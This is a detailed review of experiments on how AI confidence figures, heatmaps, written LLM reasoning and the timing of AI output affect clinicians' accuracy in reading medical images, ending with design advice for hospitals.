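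In the main experiment, 50 new participants per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

These gains came with advice that was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while participants working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. Almost anything that made them follow the advice more would have helped. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate, and in simulations the benefit shrank from 3.1 points with 85% accurate advice to 0.7 with 75%. The experiment therefore shows that exaggeration can reduce under-reliance on a more accurate adviser, but not that it can make a pair more accurate than the AI alone.

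The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which exaggerating it might help correct. But they also sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction after seeing the evidence, and in those cases exaggeration would push them further the wrong way.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the clinician's

Software can also adjust the AI's confidence to suit the user without making it less accurate. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that even a perfectly calibrated number can be hard to use if it fits badly with the user's own confidence. They call a good fit alignment, which means that when both the AI and the user are more confident of a disease, or one is and the other's confidence is unchanged, the disease is at least as likely. The AI and the user do not have to be equally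 confident.

Calibration can hide a failure of alignment. In an invented example, an AI gives each of 200 mammograms a 60% chance of cancer, and 120 of them turn out to show cancer, so the AI is perfectly calibrated.

| Radiologist's own estimate | AI's estimate | Mammograms | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 70 |
| 70% | 60% | 100 | 50 |

The cancers are more common where the radiologist is less suspicious. This could happen if old scars worried her but the AI had learned to discount them. To make the best use of the 60%, she would have to worry more about the mammograms that looked healthier to her, which no sensible radiologist would do without being told to.

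The maximum alignment error is the size of the worst such reversal, measured as the largest drop in the real frequency of disease from one group of cases to another when neither the user's confidence nor the AI's has fallen. Here it is 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this error limits how good decisions can be if the user treats higher confidence as stronger evidence. They also found such reversals in real data from members of the public on tasks involving art, sarcasm and income.

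One remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the software would show 70% when the radiologist had entered 30%, and 50% when she had entered 70%. Both numbers are accurate, and she learns more from them than from the original 60%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the picked card and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess.

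The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the badly aligned group, the visible cards tended to hide the AI's errors. If a pile had more red cards than the AI's number implied, participants saw too few of the red ones. Another group saw the same kinds of cards but had a multicalibrated AI.

| Group | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|
| Unbiased cards | 6 points |
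| Cards that exaggerated the AI's errors | 10 points |
| Cards that hid the AI's errors | 20 points |
| Cards that hid the AI's errors, multicalibrated AI | 12 points |

Participants who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group. But the groups also had different cards to judge from, so not all of that difference can be attributed to the display. The multicalibrated group gives a fairer test because only the AI's number changed. Its participants ended on the better colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess was good or bad, though the evidence was strong only for good first guesses and weak for bad ones. The researchers expect a larger effect from a finer adjustment with more data.

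According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience how best to combine the two confidences. The main practical obstacle for a hospital is that the software needs the clinician's own probability before it can choose a number to show, as well as many past cases for each combination of her confidence and the AI's. Two radiologists with different first impressions would then see different percentages for the same mammogram, so the screen would have to show why.

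### Learning from a cautious AI

Displayed confidence can also change how sure people feel about their own judgements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence drifted towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* summarises this result, saying that most participants started out overconfident and the drift made their calibration worse.

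The same drift could help if the AI were less sure than an overconfident user. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the 300 novices mentioned earlier, who judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They wanted to know whether practice with an AI's probabilities would improve people's calibration after the AI was removed.

Their AI was about 94% accurate but much less confident than that accuracy justified. The developers had trained it on people's averaged probability judgements instead of yes-or-no labels, so its probabilities had a human level of caution. The researchers showed the output of this one AI in three ways, each to 100 participants:

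- **Conservative:** the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy.
- **Recalibrated:** the same probabilities after a correction that made them match its accuracy. More than 80% of them were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%.
- **Categorical:** only the labels, "blast" (a cancerous cell) or "non-blast".

Participants first studied 40 labelled examples. The rest of the experiment had three phases:

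1. They judged 100 cells, giving a probability of cancer for each, and saw the correct answer every time.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's output after each one, in place of the correct answer.
3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. Their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

Half of the cells in each phase were cancerous, and participants knew this. The researchers compared the first phase with the third, using only each participant's first judgement of each cell. Calibration error in this table is the reliability part of the Brier score. The slope comes from the log-odds curve, and a slope of 1 is ideal.

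| Display in phase 2 | Calibration error, first phase | Calibration error, third phase | Slope, first phase | Slope, third phase | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | about the same | 0.28 | about the same | 3.0 points |
| Categorical | 0.067 | about the same | 0.29 | 0.33 | 2.6 points |

Only the conservative display improved calibration. With no general bias, a stated 90% now corresponded to a real frequency of about 77%, up from 65%, so these participants were still overconfident, but less than before. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so the conservative display had no clear advantage in teaching people to recognise cancerous cells.

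The well-calibrated display may have failed because an accurate AI nearly always shows probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A perfect AI would show only those two values, which is the same as giving people the correct answers, and earlier research had found that doing so does little for calibration. The novices were already using extreme probabilities for almost half of the cells, and an AI that used them even more often gave the novices no reason to use fewer.

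Participants could have become better calibrated by learning which cells were hard and lowering their confidence on those, or by becoming less sure about everything. Only the first would help someone decide when to ask for a second opinion.

To tell these apart, Hegeman and colleagues used the fitted log-odds curve to correct each person's probabilities for over-extremity in both phases. If someone had only moved every answer closer to 50%, the correction would undo the change and the two sets of probabilities would look alike. If they had learned which cells were hard, their corrected probabilities would be more spread out in the third phase, with clear cells separated from doubtful ones. The spread increased only slightly, and about as much in the group that had seen only labels, which contained no information about difficulty. The researchers had not planned this analysis and judged the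 result from graphs, but the accuracy results agree with it. Participants seem to have copied the AI's general caution without learning where caution was needed.

The experiment tested novices on one kind of image. It ran for a single session of about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last. Trained clinicians may also need a different correction. The radiology residents in the chest X-ray study were slightly underconfident, and a cautious AI could make them more so. The benefit depends on how the display's confidence compares with the user's, which a hospital can find out only by measuring its clinicians' confidence first.

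### The objection to altered confidence

A screen that shows 80% for a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right is misleading, even if it improves the average result. A clinician might operate at 80% but order another test at 60%. She might also repeat the number to the patient or write it in a report, where another doctor would assume it was accurate. Whoever chose the distortion would influence all those decisions without knowing anything about the patient.

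The distortion may also stop working. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their curve to data from people who used the advice briefly and got no feedback on individual answers. Clinicians who use a system for months may notice that the answers it shows with 90% confidence are often wrong, and begin to discount the number. The developer could exaggerate further, but then nobody would know what the number meant.

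Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and write that it isn't suitable for practical use. They say their aim was to show why designers need to study how people respond to confidence. Hegeman and colleagues defend altered confidence for teaching, but they distinguish this training signal from the AI's calibrated probability. The calibrated probability should stay available and accurately described. Any altered version should be disclosed as altered, have a specific purpose and be subject to oversight.

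This reply is convincing for training, because no patient's treatment depends on a practice case and a course could tell trainees that the AI's confidence is deliberately understated. But the experiment did not test whether the display still works when trainees are told this. Trainees who know that the number is too low might mentally correct it and learn nothing from the lowered number.

The reply is less useful for a real patient. If the screen shows both an undistorted 60% and an exaggerated 80%, the clinician has a good reason to ignore the 80%. The two distortions also conflict, because exaggerated confidence can improve the current answer by getting people to follow an accurate AI, while cautious confidence can improve their later judgement without the AI. A department that wants both benefits could show the undistorted probability in the clinic and use the cautious version in labelled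 training sessions.

Multicalibration avoids most of this objection because the displayed number is still an accurate probability, so a hospital would not have to mislead anyone to benefit from it. The gain in the card game was small, however.

### What radiologists ask for

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about AI software for chest X-rays. The radiologists had each used such software for four years. They most wanted a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding, but they disagreed about how much the confidence mattered, and one said she was mainly interested in the heatmap. The radiologists also wanted to know how the software calculated its confidence and which findings it was good and bad at. They didn't want a crowded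 screen, and many preferred to call up the AI's result only after forming their own opinion.

Some of these requests have been part of experiments with other displays or other users:

| Request | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| Confidence for each finding | In Tschandl's experiment, probabilities for each diagnosis helped more than similar images. In Zhang's, confidence changed when people followed the AI but not their accuracy. |
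| The AI's overall accuracy | Chen and colleagues told radiologists how accurate the AI had been, and their accuracy did not improve. The Lahore display included a benchmark figure, but nobody can separate its effect from the light's. |
| A coloured warning for low confidence (suggested by AI experts) | The Lahore display raised physicians' scores on written cases, half of them with planted errors. |

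The interviews can show which displays radiologists would accept, but they didn't measure whether any display improved diagnosis. The preferences are still useful, because clinicians may switch off a display they find annoying. One radiologist complained about software that produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. An AI expert pointed out that one extra click becomes 100 extra clicks over 100 cases.

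Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy when comparing confidence displays. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians review outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased areas on spinal MRI scans. For half of the scans, a coloured overlay showed where the AI was uncertain. With the overlay, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and reviews were faster. But the researchers had deliberately included poor outlines on a third of the 30 scans, where a good uncertainty display should lower trust. The faster reviews could mean that physicians went straight to the doubtful areas, or that they checked the rest less carefully. The experiment did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right.

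A designer choosing a display now could start with a short ranked list of calibrated probabilities that always includes the most dangerous plausible diagnosis. A warning colour is worth adding only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low and clinicians outperform it on those cases. The simplest useful test compares the display with a diagnosis shown without any confidence information, and counts separately how often clinicians adopt correct results and how often they reject wrong ones.

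## Deciding whether to add an explanation

A dermatologist who sees "Chance of melanoma: 25%" may want to know what the AI based that figure on. An explanation could lead her to accept more of the AI's correct results, though almost any persuasive addition to the screen might do the same. It could also help her reject incorrect results, but only if the explanation looks different when the AI is wrong and she can notice the difference.

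### How software makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a common way to make saliency heatmaps. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid, often 7 cells by 7, that records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes five steps:

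1. The software takes the logit, or raw score, of the result it has to explain, such as "malignant".
2. For each feature map, it calculates how much that logit would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. The average over all the cells is the map's weight. The weight is negative if the pattern counts against malignancy.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
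4. It sets negative totals to zero, so that only areas that raised the score remain.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it, usually from blue for low values to red for high ones.

If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the values of the feature maps in one cell, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights of those maps, then

heat in the cell = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …).

Suppose a small network has two feature maps, each with four cells. One responds to white specks and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to ordinary fatty tissue and has a weight of −0.2.

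| Part of the mammogram | Specks | Fatty tissue | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lower left | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The heatmap is red in the upper right, where most of the specks are. A radiologist can see that this area raised the score, but not whether the network responded to the shape of the specks, their number, or a metal clip that a surgeon left beside them. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of feature maps, and few correspond to anything a radiologist could name.

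The calculation never uses the patient's true diagnosis, so wrong results get heatmaps too. The heatmap can also suggest more precision and certainty than the network has. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers about 2% of the image, far more than a single speck. Software usually rescales the colours so that the strongest area is red, which makes a probability of 51% look as strong as 99%.

A heatmap can still reveal that an AI responded to the wrong place, for example when it reports pneumonia but the red area lies over a collarbone. But if the red area lies over a shadow in the lung that is really a tumour, the heatmap may look just like one for a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

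### Boxes, comparison images and written reasons

A marked region, such as a box or an outline, also shows a location but without the shading. With comparison images, like the similar cases in the previous section, the clinician has to work out which similarities matter.

Written reasoning can give a reason as well as a location. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the vision-language model GPT-4. A 59-year-old woman had been blind in her right eye for years and now had pain in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and more masses in the liver. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the output correctly cited her long blindness as a sign of an old eye disease, such as melanoma, which can spread. When they asked for a list of possible diagnoses with reasons,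 none of the five it gave was melanoma.

A doctor can check an argument like this against the scans and the patient's history, but she can't assume that it describes how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues note that earlier research found that such explanations don't accurately reflect the model's decision process.

### Early experiments on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 222 physicians to read eight chest X-rays. Some of the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, either with or without a mark showing where the problem was. In the six cases the researchers could analyse, the marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists'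 accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.120).

Every suggestion in that experiment was correct, so it could measure only the benefit of an explanation. A 2024 study by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues also included wrong advice. In that study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. The advice, supposedly from an AI, was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the relevant area, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

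| | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent considering the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

The small difference on wrong advice could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw boxes sided with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes seem to have made the advice more convincing without making its errors easier to find. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either form of explanation was better than none.

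The advantage of the boxes also depended on the AI confidence shown beside them. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if that confidence was below 80%, while other physicians did so only if it was 80% or more. The two groups did not clearly differ in how useful they found the advice, so asking them would not have shown a designer which form was better.

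Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes their experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The US Food and Drug Administration had called for AI developers to make their systems' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, and the researchers wanted to know whether such a review would work.

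The clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw a chest X-ray and other information about each patient. Some of the AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

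| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced clinicians' loss of accuracy from the biased models by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been less accurate than without the AI.

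Heatmaps should have worked well here, because the biased model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. When it predicted pneumonia based on a patient's age, the heatmap highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both what a heatmap is and what this particular one shows. A clinician who takes the colours as proof that the AI examined the X-ray carefully will find almost any heatmap reassuring.

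### Heatmaps on mammograms with altered grades

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that breast radiologists did much better with heatmaps in a 2026 experiment led by Pesapane. Six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms in three ways: alone, with an AI's grade, and with the grade and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. The radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision in some cases and afterwards in others.

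| | AI grade only | AI grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an altered grade shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first reading to match an altered grade | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most in absolute terms. When an altered grade was shown first, they followed it in 41.7% of cases without a heatmap and 20.0% with one. The two most experienced radiologists followed it in 30.0% of cases without a heatmap and about one in six with one.

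The order of the conditions makes this result hard to interpret. AuntMinnieEurope describes them as sequential, with the heatmaps last, and doesn't mention the order varying between readers. Before the heatmap session, the radiologists would have read the same mammograms twice and used an AI that was wrong at least 30% of the time. The gap of at least a month between sessions would help them forget individual images, but not necessarily that the AI was unreliable.

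Practice could therefore explain part of the drop, and so could a general loss of trust in the AI. If the radiologists had trusted it less, they would also have rejected more of its correct grades. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmap, which suggests they were still using good advice. To isolate the effect of the heatmaps, the researchers could have given them to half the radiologists in the second session and to the other half in the third.

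The effect is also smaller after statistical adjustment than in the raw counts. The adjusted odds of following an altered grade were 0.56 times as high with a heatmap as without one, which corresponds to a fall from 36.1% to about 24%. In the raw counts, the rate fell to 17.8%.

The researchers changed the grades after the AI had produced them, which may also have made the heatmaps unusually informative. If the heatmaps still came from the original results, a radiologist could have seen a strongly coloured lesion next to a grade that was too low, or very little colour next to one that was too high. When the AI makes a real error, the grade and the heatmap come from the same mistaken calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

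Other experiments with heatmaps found less benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in the same sequence of conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons had had the most practice by then. But these figures cover all the scans, and a heatmap that helped only when the AI was wrong might hardly have changed them.

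*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays from a hospital. The 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. They saw the AI's heatmaps, then its diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

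### Written reasoning and lists of alternatives

Spitzer and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment on written explanations. They recruited 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, making 2,020 assessments in total. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4. Of these three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

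| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

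The last two columns give ranges because the researchers separated advice with a correct explanation from advice with an incorrect one. They found no wrong diagnoses with correct step-by-step reasoning, so that cell has a single figure.

The reasoning group gained most, but it also had the most accurate advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, so GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it gave its reasoning and 15 when it gave only an answer. When it gave a list, its first choice was right on 13. Each case makes up 5% of a radiologist's score, so if radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, one more correct diagnosis from the AI could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points.

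Better advice could account for more than half of the reasoning group's 7.2-point lead over the group given bare answers. Better advice could also account for all of its 9.7-point lead over the group given the list, because three more correct diagnoses are worth up to 13.5 points. These are upper limits, since the radiologists would have solved some of those cases without help.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of advice quality in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, reasoning still did better than both other formats. When they compared only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison is fairer, but it uses fewer cases and leaves out those where the format changed GPT-4's answer. A cleaner experiment would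 keep each case's diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

The researchers argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. Their data support this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with reasoning (30%) as with a bare answer (25–31%). The benefit over the bare answer seems to have come from better advice and from radiologists being more willing to accept correct advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so none of the formats produced complementarity.

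Doctors who saw the list followed wrong advice at a high rate, which is a warning about ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, which makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. In the case of the blind eye, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. The list had no probabilities, so doctors couldn't tell how far ahead the first choice was or how likely it was that all five were wrong. A display with calibrated probabilities could add a line such as "Something else: 5%", but nobody has tested whether that would solve the problem.

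Changing the layout of an explanation may affect how clinicians feel about the AI more than how well they diagnose. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners a chatbot's advice on difficult lung cases and presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text received the highest trust ratings, and flowcharts took the longest to use. Accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts, but it averaged over 95% even when the chatbot was less reliable, so a better layout could not have improved it much.

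### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

An experiment published in *Radiology* in August 2026 shows that good written reasoning can do harm. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 chest cases with advice from a language model. In one version, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images directly and was right in 27%.

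The researchers scored the quality of the model's reasons and compared the scores with the readers' decisions. When the reasons were better, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. Readers with more expertise had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

In one case, a woman of 50 had a mass in her chest wall that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model incorrectly suggested synovial sarcoma, citing the position of the mass and how strongly it took up contrast dye. The researchers rated this explanation 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first missed a fungal infection. The model identified it and gave an excellent explanation, and all five readers ended with the correct diagnosis.

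The averages from the ten datasets in the second section give a rough idea of how these effects balance. In 21 of every 100 cases, only the AI was right, and people adopted its answer in 34% of them. In another 13, only the person was right, and people adopted the AI's wrong answer in 20% of them. With the Korean odds, better reasons would raise the 34% to 39% and the 20% to 30%. For every 100 cases, people would gain about 1.1 right answers and lose about 1.3, so the more persuasive explanations would leave them no better off.

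That calculation assumes that the quality of the reasons caused the difference. It may not have, because the researchers did not assign good and bad reasons at random. A language model can probably argue better for a wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one, and readers would be more likely to accept such a diagnosis whatever the model wrote.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
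|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Marked region or none | Accuracy 5.7 points higher for non-radiologists, 3.4 for radiologists | Not tested |
| Johns Hopkins experiment | Marked region or comparison image | Accuracy 7.5 points higher with the region | No clear difference |
| University of Michigan | Heatmap or none | Accuracy 1.5 points higher with a sound model | No clear difference with a biased model |
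| AuntMinnieEurope | Heatmap or none | No separate figure for the heatmap | Readers followed altered grades about half as often |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Reasoning or bare answer | Readers followed correct advice somewhat more often | Little difference |
| AuntMinnie | Better or worse reasoning | Readers rejected less correct advice | Readers accepted more wrong advice |

The results are more consistent for cases where the AI was right. Explanations generally made readers more willing to accept correct advice, or more accurate when they had it. Only Pesapane's experiment found that an explanation clearly protected readers from wrong advice, but it had six readers and probably used a fixed order.

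The type of AI error could explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the Korean case, the model described the right mass but gave it the wrong name, so checking the location would not have helped. In Pesapane's experiment, the wrong grades may have conflicted with the heatmaps. The biased model in Michigan relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. A heatmap can reveal this, but the clinicians had to know that a coloured bone meant the AI had used it and that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia.

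Expertise probably also matters. Pesapane's readers were all breast radiologists, while Jabbour's worked on hospital wards and did not specialise in reading X-rays. In the Korean experiment, more expert readers were less likely to accept wrong advice. The people who gain most from a correct explanation, such as the non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, may also be the least able to recognise a bad one.

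An explanation can also make checking easier or harder. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, designed one to send readers back to the image. Their 56 participants, from medical students to senior physicians, looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, and the AI's advice was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that named an area to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence figure or heatmap.

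When the AI was wrong, the card got participants to check more, but many still reached the wrong answer. Those with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others, and spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray instead of 4.3. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% in the other group. The difference is only about nine readings out of 168 in each group, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis.

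### A rule for choosing

A designer should add an explanation only if it addresses an error the AI makes and the clinicians who will use it can check it against the image. To find these errors, the designer needs a set of local cases in which the AI was wrong and a clinician reading alone was right. These are the cases in which an explanation could prevent automation bias.

| What went wrong | Explanation that could reveal it | What the clinician has to check |
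|---|---|---|
| The AI responded to the wrong place, such as a bone or a metal clip | Heatmap or marked region | Whether that place could show the disease |
| The AI found the right place but misinterpreted it | Written findings, or comparison images that include the main alternative | Whether each finding is visible, and whether it fits the alternative equally well |
| The AI overlooked the disease | Usually none of these | The whole image, without relying on the AI |

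The last row matters most in screening, where a missed cancer may go untreated until the next round. If a system adds heatmap markings only above a certain score, as one of the Norwegian systems does, the radiologist has no explanation to question when a cancer scores lower.

Clinicians should learn what a bad explanation looks like before they use the display with patients. In his column on training, Pesapane says that an explanation should prompt radiologists to look again and never reassure them. Written reasons are easier to use this way if each one names a visible feature and its location, such as "irregular specks in the upper right", rather than making a general claim like "features typical of malignancy".

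The evaluator then compares the display with and without the explanation, using the same AI results in both versions and a random order. Let *A* be the number of cases in which only the AI is right, and *C* the number in which only the clinician is right. If the explanation changes how often clinicians adopt the AI's correct results by *r*, and how often they adopt its wrong ones by *w*, then

change in right answers = *A* × *r* − *C* × *w*.

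With the average numbers of 21 and 13, an explanation that raised both rates by 10 percentage points would add 2.1 right answers and lose 1.3. This net gain would come only from clinicians following a fairly accurate AI more often, which a hospital could achieve without an explanation.

A plain outline of the finding is worth including even before such a test, because a radiologist who sees a score of 82 can't check it unless she knows which specks it refers to.

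## Deciding when the AI result appears and when it is withheld

When the AI outlines specks on a mammogram, the outline draws the radiologist's attention to them, and she may search the rest of the breast less carefully. Showing the outline only after she has recorded her own reading keeps it from affecting that search. But by then she has committed to an opinion, and she may keep it even when the AI is right.

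A designer can choose among four workflows:

| Workflow | Error it invites | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | Automation bias, including missing whatever the AI leaves unmarked | Little on average, but more marks take longer to check |
| AI after a recorded first reading | Under-reliance, because clinicians anchor on their own reading | An extra entry for every case, and a second look when the two disagree |
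| AI on request | Under-reliance when a clinician is sure of a wrong diagnosis and doesn't ask | None unless the clinician asks |
| AI on selected cases only | Lost correct advice, and wrong conclusions from the AI's silence | Less reading time, but someone has to build and maintain the selection |

Showing the AI result only when clinicians ask for it has had little testing in medical imaging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) note in *Who Goes First?* that in earlier research, asking or waiting for the AI's help made people rely on it less and perform better, but also take longer. Letting clinicians ask works only if they know when they need help. The two radiologists in the soft-tissue study were almost always right when they felt sure, so they would have lost little by not asking in those cases. The internists whose confidence barely fell on hard cases would have lost much more.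 According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, researchers are now comparing showing the result immediately with showing it on request.

### What AI marks do to a reader's search

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the easiest way to avoid anchoring on someone else's answer. The Nottingham eye-tracking study from the first section suggests how an early AI result can do harm.

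In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen many cases the AI got wrong: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked. Cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

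| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Cancers the AI missed: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| False AI marks: median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| False AI marks: length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Accounts of the last row differ. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* and Pesapane's column link the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The researchers' abstract and Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) link them to the false marks, and Hall quotes the researchers on a "more superficial review" of those marks. The fall in the number of fixations is therefore better evidence that readers searched less when the AI missed a cancer.

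Searching fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity dropped by almost half, so reduced searching probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Reading the images before seeing the AI result would protect the search, but a radiologist could still delete a correct finding after seeing that the AI hadn't marked it.

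The loss could be large. In the invented screening table from the first section, the AI missed 20 of 80 cancers. At the Nottingham rates, radiologists working alone would find about 14.2 of those 20, compared with about 7.8 with the AI. To offset this loss, the AI would have to raise their sensitivity on the other 60 cancers by about 11 percentage points.

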